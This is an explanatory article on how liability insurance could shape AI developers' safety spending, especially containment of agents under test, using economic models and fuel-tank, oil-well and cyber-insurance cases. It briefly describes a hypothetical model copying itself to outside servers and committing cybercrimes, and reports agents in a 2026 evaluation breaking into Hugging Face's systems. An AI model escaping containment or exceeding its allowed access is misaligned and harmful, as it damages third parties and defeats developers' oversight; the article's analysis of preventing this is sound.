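# How insurers influence AI safety practices they pay for but do not control

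## What does it mean to pay for safety without controlling it?

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays the damages a policyholder owes to others. Drivers, doctors and factories buy it, and so can frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The contract moves the cost of an accident to the insurer, but the policyholder still makes the decisions that affect how likely the accident is. This is an example of payer-controller separation, in which one party bears the cost of harm, or of a safety measure, and another decides how much safety there is.

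Take a developer that tests AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, before it releases them. It runs the tests in a closed environment, and it has to decide whether to fund stronger containment: tighter network isolation, more staff to watch the runs, a faster way to cut off an agent that gets out. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes the kind of accident that containment should prevent. A model still under test copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, a start-up in the AI insurance business.)

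### How a liability policy works

The premium is the price of a policy, and the insurer usually sets it for one year. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer buys a policy with a $50 million limit and a $1 million deductible, and that an escaped agent does $30 million of damage to another company. The developer pays $1 million and the insurer pays $29 million. If the damage were $200 million, the insurer would pay $50 million and the developer would owe the other $150 million.

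In underwriting, an insurer decides before selling a policy whether to cover the applicant, at what price and on what terms. The terms include exclusions, which remove a kind of loss from the policy, and conditions of coverage, which are practices the policyholder must follow to get the policy, keep it or be paid under it. According to *Commercial general liability insurance*, a Texas Department of Insurance guide for business owners, most general liability policies exclude pollution, and a firm with a serious pollution risk may choose to buy a separate policy.

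At renewal, the insurer can change the price or terms, or decline to renew. It has fewer options during the year. In Texas, once a policy has run for 60 days, a licensed insurer may cancel it only for listed reasons, including fraud, unpaid premiums and an increase in hazard within the policyholder's control that would raise the rate. A developer that loosened its containment mid-year might fall under that last reason, but the insurer would have to notice first. The routine check in this kind of insurance is the premium audit, which compares the policyholder's actual payroll or sales with the estimate used to set the premium. The audit would not help the insurer much here, because it shows how much business the policyholder did but little about how carefully it operated.

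Liability insurance also differs from insurance on one's own losses. If a faulty gas appliance burns down a customer's house, the installer's liability policy may pay for the house but not the appliance, according to the Texas Department of Insurance. A homeowner with fire insurance still has a reason to be careful, because they don't want to lose the house or be inside it when it burns. A developer has less of that kind of stake when its agent damages a stranger's systems, so Trout expects insurance to weaken care more when it covers harm to others.

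The insurer has a financial stake in harm from AI only if the policyholder is legally liable for it. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies four branches of US law that could make someone pay for such harm. Negligence law applies to those who fail to take reasonable care. Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products. Those who engage in abnormally dangerous activities can be liable even if they were careful. Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, a rule that courts could plausibly extend to AI agents. If none of these applied to an AI's escape from a test environment, the insurer would owe nothing for it and would have no financial reason to care about containment.

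### Who pays and who decides

In the simplest form of payer-controller separation, the insurer pays for harm and the developer decides how much care to take, including how much to spend on containment and when a test is safe enough to start. The insurer can influence these decisions only through the premium, which it can lower for a developer with better containment. Whether this changes the developer's spending depends on how the discount compares with the cost of the extra containment.

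An insurer can also pay for the safety measure itself. It might hire specialists to attack the test environment and look for ways out, or buy the developer a monitoring tool. The developer then decides which runs the tool covers, who reads the alerts, and whether to delay the next test until the holes the specialists found are repaired. The insurer has no say in these decisions unless it bargained for one. It may also lose the benefit, since the developer can take its improved containment to a rival insurer the following year.

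Sometimes the developer pays for a safety measure that the insurer requires. For example, if an insurer requires that no agent under test can reach the open internet, the developer must fund the engineering work and accept slower tests. The insurer could ask for too much because it does not bear the expense. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, expect competition to discourage this, because customers will accept a costly requirement when the policy offers them more coverage for less money, and insurers that get the balance wrong will lose business. The same competition limits how strict any one insurer can be, since a developer that dislikes a requirement can look for an insurer that does not impose it. If the developer accepts the requirement, its own staff still configure the network, so the insurer controls the wording of the requirement more than what happens in the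 laboratory.

### Moral hazard, empty pockets and bad risks

Moral hazard is the fall in a party's incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. In the example, insurance reduces what the developer pays from the whole $30 million to $1 million, so a containment upgrade that once seemed worth its price may no longer seem so. This can happen without recklessness, because containment competes with other projects for money and the financial case for it is now weaker. Trout thinks the size of the effect depends mainly on the policy limit, because more coverage lets the policyholder ignore more of the loss.

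A developer must pay for losses above its policy limit itself, which gives it a reason to be careful only if it has the money to pay. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe, and so too little reason to avoid them. A company with $100 million in assets can lose at most $100 million, whether its agent does $200 million of damage or $2 billion. It also has little reason to buy insurance against a debt that no court could collect. The textbook argument for compulsory insurance is that, if the insurer priced the risk properly, the company would pay toward those large losses every year while it was still solvent, and could lower its premium by taking more care.

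Trout notes a complication from the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a nearly insolvent firm spends money on care, it might otherwise have lost that money to its victims in court. Care therefore costs the firm less than it seems to, and in theory the firm could even take too much. This effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, so it offers little reassurance about a rare and very large disaster.

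Adverse selection arises earlier, when companies decide whether to buy insurance. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the national association of US state insurance regulators, defines it as the tendency of those with an above-average probability of loss to seek more coverage. Suppose one developer contains its agents well and another does it badly, but the insurer cannot tell them apart and charges both an average price. The careful developer finds this too expensive and leaves. The insurer then has to raise the price because the customers who stay, including the careless developer, are riskier on average.

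Both adverse selection and moral hazard depend on what the insurer can find out. Economists commonly assume that policyholders know more about their own risk than the insurer does. In a shorter version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue agree that policyholders know which precautions they have taken, but argue that they often don't know how much a precaution reduces the risk, while an insurer with many customers may. This argument is persuasive for sprinklers and car alarms but less so for the containment of AI agents, where the technology changes quickly and the developer may be the only party that has watched its agents try to escape.

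### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers can, and already do, replace or supplement some government safety regulation, and sometimes do it better. Insurance creates moral hazard because the insurer bears most of the loss once the policyholder has paid the premium, but this also gives the insurer a reason to look for cheap precautions. Competition gives it another, since an insurer with safer customers can charge less and sell more. They add that an insurer's interests will not always match society's. Ben-Shahar and Logue list eleven tools insurers can use, seven before a loss and four after it. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to the containment example.

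| Tool | What an insurer might do about containment |
|---|---|
| *Before a loss* | |
| Differentiated premiums | Charge less if the developer isolates its test environment |
| Deductibles and copayments | Leave the developer to pay the first $1 million |
| Refusal to insure | Turn away a developer that tests agents on its ordinary network |
| Coaching | Send engineers to advise on weak points |
| Private safety codes | Write a containment standard and tie coverage to it |
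| Research and development | Fund work on better containment methods |
| Influence on government regulation | Lobby for a legal minimum |
| *After a loss* | |
| Claims management | Investigate how the agent got out and what harm it did |
| Mitigation of loss | Require the developer to limit the damage or forfeit payment |
| Exclusions | Refuse to cover tests that run without monitoring |
| Ex post underwriting | Rescind the policy if the developer misdescribed its containment |

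Checking every application closely is expensive, so an insurer may accept most answers and examine them only when a customer makes a claim. If it then finds a material falsehood on which it relied, it can rescind the policy and pay nothing. This threat encourages honest applications, but it gives a developer that honestly reports weak containment no reason to strengthen it. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, describes similar tools in seven categories, with separate ones for contract design and loss prevention services.

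Insurers may not use the tools available to them, and using them may not reduce harm. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers' efforts nearly always just offset some of the carelessness that insurance itself creates, and rarely reduce risk below what it would be without insurance. They also pointed to cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or helped policyholders avoid liability rather than accidents.

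Trout turns this dispute into a test. He starts from an ideal company that faces the full cost of the harm it does and takes the efficient amount of care, the point at which one more dollar of precaution would prevent one dollar of harm. Real companies miss that point because of what he calls distortions, such as having too little money to pay for the harm, pressure from competitors, hope of a government bailout or overconfidence. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which lowers care, and the insurer's own efforts, which raise it. Insurance has a net regulatory effect when those efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds, which requires that distortions had already skewed the company's incentives before the insurer arrived.

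Suppose efficient containment would leave the developer with a 1 per cent chance of a serious escape each year, but competition leads it to accept 3 per cent. It then buys insurance and takes less care, which would raise the chance to 4 per cent if the insurer did nothing. If the insurer's conditions bring the chance down to 2 per cent, insurance has made an escape less likely. If they bring it down only to 3.5 per cent, the insurer has offset half the increase, but an escape is still more likely than before the developer bought insurance, though victims are more likely to be paid. If the developer had started at 1 per cent, the best an insurer could do is return it to that level, because reducing the chance further would cost more than the harm it prevented.

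Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that frontier AI meets the first requirement. Developers are racing for a market that may reward only a few winners. Each pays in full for its safety research while competitors share in the results, and a disaster caused by any one of them would hurt them all. He adds that a catastrophe could leave a developer insolvent, and that young companies tend to neglect rare and severe risks. Better containment fits this account well, since a developer that worked out how to hold its agents securely would pay for the research and others would copy the method.

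AIUC would gain if policymakers accepted Trout's argument, though he states that he completed the research before he joined the company and that AIUC did not fund it. His framework rests mainly on economic theory, and he does not try to estimate the size of any effect, so it can help identify where an insurer might do some good but not how much. By the framework's criteria, the escape of an agent under test is a promising case for insurance. The victims may be strangers to the developer who cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere, so the developer faces little of the customer pressure that an ordinary faulty product would bring. But Trout thinks governments would have to intervene in the insurance market before insurers could fulfill this potential.

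## When does a premium change what a developer spends on safety?

A lower premium gives a developer a financial reason to improve its containment only if the discount exceeds the cost of the improvement. The size of the discount depends on how much of the harm the policy covers and how well the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. A standard economic model shows how both factors affect the developer's decision. Studies of US fuel tanks and oil wells show what happened when insurance requirements changed for companies that had paid little for their own accidents.

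### The model

Let x be what a company spends on care in a year, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the harm an accident would do. More spending lowers the chance. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)·L

and the efficient level of care is the x that makes this total smallest. For this benchmark Trout cites the economist Steven Shavell's *Foundations of Economic Analysis of Law* (2004), a standard work on how liability affects precaution.

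A company without insurance pays for harm out of its own assets, A, and cannot lose more than it has. It therefore minimizes

x + p(x)·min(L, A)

where min(L, A) means the smaller of the two. If the company can pay for the whole harm, its total is the same as society's and it takes the efficient amount of care. If it can't, it is judgment-proof for the remainder and spends too little.

Suppose the company buys a policy that covers the whole harm. Its costs are then its spending on care, x, plus the premium. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the company does, care brings no financial return and the company does best by spending nothing on it, which is the extreme case of moral hazard. Under perfect risk-based pricing, the insurer sets the premium at the company's own expected losses, p(x)·L. The company then minimizes x + p(x)·L, so it takes the efficient amount of care even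 if it could never have paid for the harm itself.

The model leaves out a lot, including the expenses and profit that insurers add to the premium and the customers and staff that a real company would lose after a disaster. But it is detailed enough to show how large a discount has to be to change what a developer spends on safety.

### A $15 million safety measure

In this invented example, a developer has $1 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that one of its agents escapes during a test and does $5 billion of harm. Better containment would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent and cost $15 million a year. It would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year (0.5 per cent of $5 billion), so society gains if the developer buys it. The table shows what the developer itself would save under five arrangements.

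| Arrangement | Source of the developer's saving | Saving per year | Does it buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.5% of its own $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| Full cover, flat premium | None | $0 | No |
| Full cover, fully responsive premium | Premium falls from $50 million to $25 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Full cover, insurer credits half the improvement | Premium falls from $50 million to $37.5 million | $12.5 million | No |
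| $1.5 billion limit, fully responsive premium | $7.5 million off the premium, plus $5 million on its own exposure above the limit | $12.5 million | No |

With full cover and a flat premium, the developer has even less reason to spend on safety than it had without insurance. A responsive premium corrects this only if the insurer credits most of the improvement. In this example, the insurer would have to credit more than 60 per cent of it for the discount to exceed the $15 million cost.

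In the last row, the harm exceeds the policy limit by $3.5 billion. The developer can lose only $1 billion of that, so the other $2.5 billion falls on the victims and has no effect on anyone's spending. Even with an insurer that priced perfectly, the limit would have to exceed $2 billion before the developer bought the measure. More generally, if M is the policy limit and s is the share of the improvement that the insurer credits, the measure saves the developer

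(fall in p) × [s·M + min(L − M, A)]

and here the amount in the square brackets has to exceed $3 billion.

The developer might not want full cover, even if that policy would lead it to improve its containment. A fair premium would be $50 million a year, or $25 million after the improvements. Without insurance, the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million a year, because its victims would bear most of the harm. The $1.5 billion policy would cost about $15 million a year and would not save the developer from bankruptcy after a $5 billion escape. That risk therefore gives the developer little reason to buy the policy, though it might still do so to cover smaller accidents or because a customer insisted.

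An insurer that can't observe how careful a policyholder is may instead leave part of each loss with the policyholder. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, model such a contract for a company that sells an AI system for medical diagnosis. The company chooses how much effort to put into the system, which in their example means how much training data to collect. The insurer sees the losses but not the effort. It sets a premium and the share of the loss it will cover, knowing that the company will then choose the effort that suits it best. The terms must also make the policy worth buying for the company.

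If the premium cannot vary with the developer's safety effort, the uncovered share of a loss gives the developer its financial reason to improve the system. This helps only if the developer can afford that share. In the containment example, the developer can pay at most $1 billion of the $5 billion harm, so with a flat premium, even the largest deductible could not make the measure worth more than $5 million a year to the developer.

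### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks at gas stations allow an unusually direct comparison of flat and risk-based pricing. Steel tanks corrode and can leak into groundwater, and a serious cleanup can cost more than a small station will ever earn. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules requiring tank owners to show they could pay for leaks, either by buying private insurance or by joining a state fund with comparable coverage. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same small fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, and raised most of their money from a fuel tax. This fee was close to the flat premium in the second row of the table above.

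By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

The private insurers' prices varied widely with the equipment. In 1997, three insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year for a new three-tank system made of reinforced fiberglass. For a bare steel system from 1975, two of them quoted $3,800 and $5,610 and the third refused to cover it. An earlier leak also raised the premium, by 10 to 20 per cent at one large insurer, Zurich in North America.

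These differences were large enough to affect when an owner replaced old tanks. At Zurich's 2004 rates, a station with three single-walled, 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner. Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing a $100,000 replacement forward by a year would cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest, so the discount slightly exceeded the cost. Owners covered by a state fund faced the same cost but received no discount.

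| State | Insurance after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in cleanup costs.

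About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. These stations reduced the number of tanks in service by 16 per cent, while the number at similar stations in Illinois barely changed. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. The stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more often, though Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

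The design avoids a problem that affects many studies of insurance. Yin and colleagues give the example of Kansas banks, which failed more often if they belonged to the state's deposit insurance system. Insurance may have made those banks reckless, or reckless banks may have been keener to join. Such adverse selection could have had little effect with fuel tanks, because the state funds were so cheap that practically every owner used one until Michigan's fund closed.

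Only one state switched, though, so anything else that changed in Michigan around 1995 could have contributed to the result. Michigan also began with older tanks and more leaks, which gave it more room to improve. The data don't show what individual owners spent on prevention, so the researchers inferred it from which tanks and stations closed. They thought it unlikely that privately insured owners were simply reporting fewer of their leaks, because failing to report a suspected leak could bring a penalty of $11,000 a day and inspectors check for leaks whenever an owner removes a tank. They called for other researchers to repeat the work in the nine states that had since closed their own funds.

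The study supports the model's prediction that companies take more care under a responsive premium than under a flat one. But because it compares two kinds of insurance, it can't show that Michigan's stations were safer than they would have been with no insurance, which Trout's net regulatory effect would require. Price also wasn't the insurers' only tool, since they sometimes refused to cover the worst tanks.

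### Oil wells in Texas

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas operators to post a bond, a guarantee from an outside firm that the money would be there if the operator failed to pay. Before then, many small companies could drill, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug their wells. In the model's terms, a company's assets no longer limited what its accidents could cost it. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based their premiums on a company's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record.

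*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures the law's effects by comparing operators that already had a bond with operators that did not yet need one in the same month. This comparison was possible because each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the state regulator had already assigned the renewal months.

Many small companies left the industry. The exit rate among the smallest fifth of operators was 16.5 per cent in 2001 and 28.3 per cent in 2002, according to Boomhower's online appendix, before it fell back to 8.4 per cent. Among the largest fifth, it went from 7.0 to 7.1 per cent. The smallest four-fifths of operators also cut their output by about 5 per cent on average when they became bonded. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

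After the law, departing companies abandoned a total of about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by roughly 23 per cent, with most of the improvement among small firms. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The blowout estimate is somewhat uncertain because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual companies, so he relied on statewide monthly totals. The estimated fall was 51 per cent when he used Louisiana, which had no such law, as a comparison. The findings on exit and abandoned wells were more robust. Exit from the industry rose by 6.6 percentage points in the Texas data alone and by 7.5 points relative to Louisiana. The share of departing companies that abandoned wells fell by 4.7 and 4.6 points respectively.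 The Louisiana comparison was too imprecise to confirm the fall in output.

The Texas evidence is more about companies that cannot pay for the damage they cause than about discounts for care. Some small operators may have become more careful to get a cheaper bond, but others shrank or left because they could not afford one. A theoretical paper on fuel tanks, *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, helps explain why fines had not already had this effect. Small firms escape fines through bankruptcy, and regulators lack the staff to check every firm against a safety mandate. The paper argues that insurance can work where both fail because it makes the firm pay before an accident.

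A company can also avoid the cost by passing the risk to someone else. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that oil and gas companies often transfer their wells, especially those that earn little. These low-earning wells are particularly likely to go to companies with low revenue, and the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer might try something similar by moving its riskiest tests to a subsidiary with few assets, which would lower the developer's premium without making the tests safer.

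### Can an insurer observe a developer's care?

The tank insurers could set responsive premiums because the main signs of care were easy to check. These were the tank's age, its material and whether the site had leaked before, all of which were known to affect the chance of a leak. To do the same for a developer that tests agents, an insurer would need to know how well the test environment contains them and how much any improvement reduces the chance of an escape.

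AI evaluations are the most obvious source of this information. An evaluation might measure how often a model makes false statements, whether it can carry out a cyberattack, or how it responds to thousands of attempts to make it misbehave. In June 2026 Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker (reinsurance is insurance bought by insurers), concluded that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose." The insurance consultant Joerg Proeve quotes this finding in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* and largely agrees.

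Benchmarks record how a model performs in controlled tests, while losses happen when people use it. Proeve points out that a model's rate of false statements varies with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how a test result relates to the frequency of losses, how large those losses are likely to be, and how they would add up across all its customers. Proeve has not seen anyone demonstrate this publicly. If a developer improved its score by ten points, the insurer would not know whether to cut the premium by $1 million or $20 million.

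The containment example poses another problem because much of the risk comes from the developer's own practices. The same model is more dangerous when it is poorly isolated, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) attributes the breach to weakened safeguards and failed containment. To price such a risk beforehand, an insurer would have needed access to the test setup as well as the model's scores.

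Insurers can't get the access they need from outside the company. In cyber insurance, security-rating firms can scan a company's internet connections for known weaknesses, but Insurance Thought Leadership notes that a scan would not reveal what authority an AI agent has or what happens when it makes a wrong decision. The developer would have to share internal records, and it may fear that the insurer will use them to dispute a claim.

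The insurer may not want to look for weaknesses either. Proeve, who worked for a cyber insurance firm, says an insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it can face a claim itself. Some insurers therefore prefer not to know. He expects this problem to be worse with AI, where weaknesses are harder to define and may have no simple fix.

Many insurers therefore examine a developer's governance instead, asking, for example, who approves a new system and whether a person oversees it. These questions are easier to answer, but a developer can have good written procedures and poor containment. Cyber insurers had a similar problem with security questionnaires, and Proeve doubts that governance checks will be enough for AI.

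### Pricing without a record of losses

Weil, a law professor who wants insurance to be compulsory for developers, thinks critics ask for more precision than insurers need. An insurer needs a price at which it is willing to take the risk, not the exact probability of a disaster, and it can set that price high when there is little evidence. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses, and from 1957 they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had not yet had a meltdown.

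Weil suggests basing premiums on things an insurer can observe before any loss, including the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys its models. The insurer would reassess the policy after a major change, such as a new training run or the public release of a model's weights. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. Weil calls this surcharge a tax on "opacity and misalignment" and expects developers to respond by improving their evaluations, monitoring and containment.

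Insurers cover satellites and reactors even though they can't measure those risks well. An insurer can make money with prices that are roughly right on average, but those prices may give a customer no reason to change anything. In the third and fourth rows of the containment table, the starting premium and policy limit are the same, but the developer buys the measure in only one case because the two premiums change by different amounts when the developer improves.

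A surcharge on developers the insurer can't assess gives them a clearer reason to be open than to be safe. Suppose the insurer assumes that any such developer has a 2 per cent chance of an escape costing $5 billion, and charges it $100 million. A developer that opens its records and shows that the chance is really 1 per cent would save $50 million, which could pay for a lot of inspection. Better containment would save it another $25 million only if it convinced the insurer that the chance had fallen to 0.5 per cent. The records would help, but the insurer would still need a way to estimate risk from them. If it could only tell well documented developers from badly documented ones, the best documented would get the discount whether or not they bought the new containment.

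Over time, more of the premium may depend on what the developer does about safety, because insurers may have less uncertainty to charge for. Ge and Zhu divide the loss from an AI system into a part that the company's effort can reduce and a part that comes from the system's unpredictability. They expect the second part to shrink as people learn more about AI, and they recommend that insurers adjust premiums as it does. Insurance for fuel tanks reached this point because corrosion is slow, well understood and much the same from one station to the next. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so an insurer may not have long to learn from one model before the next arrives.

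Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer is itself judgment-proof if a catastrophe would cost far more than it could pay, so it has little reason to price the excess. He limits his argument to harms that private capital can cover, and adds that tighter security, containment and monitoring would reduce both these harms and the extreme ones. If so, a premium based only on the smaller harms would still encourage some protection against the larger ones, but the discount would be too small to justify measures that mainly prevent catastrophes.

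### Charging for scale

A company can reduce the harm it is expected to cause by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. Economists call how careful it is its care level and how much of the activity it does its activity level. A driver's care level is how cautiously they drive each mile, and their activity level is how many miles they drive. Trout focuses on care because insurers usually find it harder to assess than activity, and thinks that if insurers can correct care, their effect on activity more or less follows.

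Because activity is easier to observe, even a crude premium can affect it. Suppose a developer runs 100 risky tests a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape that causes $5 billion in harm. The expected harm from each test is $500,000, but a developer with $1 billion in assets stands to lose an average of only $100,000 per test. Without insurance, it will run any test worth more than $100,000 to it. If an insurer charges $500,000 per test, the developer will drop the tests worth less than that. The insurer only has to count the tests and doesn't need to know how the developer's containment compares with anyone else's.

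The per-test premium gives the developer no reason to improve its containment, because careful and careless developers pay the same for each test. It also works only if the insurer counts something that tracks the likely loss. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that insurers selling standard technology policies set the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without assessing how the AI behaves. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how many people use a product. In Ge and Zhu's model of AI diagnosis, the loss grows in proportion to the number of users, since one faulty system can misdiagnose far more patients than one doctor can.

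Revenue is a poor guide to the risk from tests that a developer runs before it has anything to sell. If its premium were based on revenue, a company could double the number of agents under test without paying more until its sales rose. Basing premiums on headcount could even discourage safety, since a developer that hired more people to watch its tests might pay more. Training compute, which Weil suggests, is closer to the source of the risk, but it would still not reflect the risk from a developer that trained one model and tested it recklessly for a year.

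The benefit of reducing an activity also depends on who takes over the work. In Texas, production moved from small companies to larger ones that broke fewer rules, so the environment benefited when the small companies cut back. If an insured AI developer ran fewer tests because of its premium, a competitor with weaker containment or no insurance might gain customers and run more. The insurer would then reduce its own losses without necessarily reducing total harm.

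## What can an insurer demand as a condition of coverage?

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer with weak containment even if it can't work out how much to charge for the risk. A condition of coverage is easier to set than a risk-based premium because the insurer has to check whether the developer follows a practice, but doesn't need to know how many dollars of harm the practice prevents.

The developer also has to want the policy. In the example of the $15 million safety measure, full cover and the measure together would cost the developer $30 million a year more than its own expected loss. Unless it has some other reason to buy the policy, it will go without insurance, and the condition will not improve its containment.

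### From application to renewal

An insurer can make demands at every stage of a policy, but what it can check varies widely. The table below includes sublimits, which are lower caps on what the insurer will pay for one kind of loss.

| Stage | What the insurer can ask for | What it can check | What the developer still decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Written answers, signed by an executive | Whether the answers are complete and consistent | How carefully its staff confirm them |
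| Testing before cover | Access for an outside tester | How the system performs that week | What it changes after the tester leaves |
| Required practices | For example, no open internet access during tests | Settings and logs, if the contract gives access | Staffing, configuration and exceptions made under deadline |
| Exclusions and sublimits | Nothing, since they only limit what the insurer pays | The cause of a loss, afterwards | Whether to run the excluded tests uninsured |
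| Duty to report changes | Notice of new models or riskier tests | Very little until something goes wrong | Which changes are big enough to report |
| Mid-term review | A meeting, recent records or a fresh test | Whatever the contract opens to it | Whether to follow advice that isn't a condition |
| Cancellation | A repair, with loss of cover as the alternative | Whether a legal ground for cancelling exists | Whether to repair or look for another insurer |
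| Claim | Logs, interviews and help with the investigation | More than at any other stage | What to change before the next test |
| Renewal | New answers and stricter terms | The year's claims and reported incidents | Whether to accept the terms |

An insurer has the most power before it issues the policy, when it can refuse coverage, but it has the most information after an accident, when it can read the logs and question the staff. While the policy is in force, it depends largely on what the developer tells it. For example, a policy might require the developer to report any significant change to its testing. Within a few months the developer might replace the model, double the number of agents and give them a new tool, and its own staff would judge which of these changes was significant.

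Exclusions cost insurers little to use because nobody has to inspect anything in advance. But if a policy excludes tests with open internet access, the developer can still run them uninsured, and the insurer has no financial reason to care how they go. Covering those tests up to a sublimit of $5 million would give the insurer a small stake in them.

Cancellation is an insurer's strongest threat during the policy year, but laws such as Texas's restrict it, and an insurer that cancels loses its influence over the developer. Threatening not to renew is easier. For example, the insurer can announce in March that it won't renew in December unless the developer has separated its test network from its ordinary one. The developer has nine months to do the work or find a more lenient insurer.

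### When an answer is false

Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for proof of identity beyond a password. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover. According to JD Supra (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS's chief executive had to sign a form attesting that the company used multi-factor authentication. Travelers issued the policy in April 2022, with a limit of $1 million according to Reed Smith (2022). In May, criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, apparently for the second time in two years.

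Travelers then found that ICS had used multi-factor authentication to protect its firewall but not its server, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Travelers refused the claim and sued in July to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed rather than cancelling it from that day on. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers argued that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth. Seven weeks later, the two companies asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception. They agreed that nobody could claim anything under it, Insurance Journal reported.

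Because ICS agreed, no judge had to decide whether the form was false or what would follow if the mistake was innocent. The case still shows that an insurer learns little from a signed answer. Travelers had required the practice and obtained a signature, but discovered the gap only after the attack.

Rescission would have limited use against a frontier developer because it concerns what the applicant said before the policy began. A developer that truthfully described its containment measures when it applied in January, then loosened them in March, would not have misrepresented anything. To guard against such changes, the insurer needs a condition that applies throughout the policy term.

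An insurer needs to word a condition of coverage precisely. US courts generally read ambiguous policy wording in the policyholder's favor, because the insurer wrote it. If a policy required "secure containment" and an AI agent escaped, the developer could argue that its precautions were normal for the industry and therefore secure. A list of connections that must be blocked and maximum response times would leave less room for dispute. But a precise list goes out of date sooner, and a developer can follow it to the letter while leaving open a route that nobody thought to include.

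### The legal risk of inspecting

An insurer that inspects a policyholder's operations can become liable for what its inspector misses. US law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts a rescue must use reasonable care. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, explains how courts extended this rule to safety inspections. An insurer that undertakes to make a policyholder's operations safer for other people may owe them reasonable care if someone relies on its work.

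Logue's research assistants found 171 reported cases of this kind against insurers, in 41 jurisdictions. Of these, 107 involved insurance for workplace injuries and 33 involved property insurance, often for boilers and other machinery. Insurers commonly argue that they inspected only to decide whether to offer cover, so nobody else should have relied on the inspection. Some courts accept this, while others ask whether anyone actually relied on it. Courts also disagree about policy clauses in which the insurer disclaims responsibility for its inspections.

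In one case, a man lost his arm when it was caught in the rollers of a hay baler. The manufacturer's liability insurer had reviewed the baler's design, warning labels and operating manual and had suggested improvements. The manufacturer employed no safety engineers and had chosen this insurer partly for its inspections. In 1990 a federal court in Kansas held that the insurer could be liable to the injured man and refused to enforce the insurer's disclaimer.

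A frontier developer employs its own safety engineers, so a victim would find it harder to show that the developer relied on an insurer's inspection. A small business that bought an AI agent and trusted the insurer's test of it would look more like the hay baler manufacturer.

Officials at several large insurers told Logue that fear of such suits made them reluctant to get involved in their customers' safety decisions. He could not verify this, because only the insurers have the data. Twenty states have statutes that appear to limit these suits. The Massachusetts statute, which Agency Checklists reproduces, protects insurers whether they provide safety inspections or fail to.

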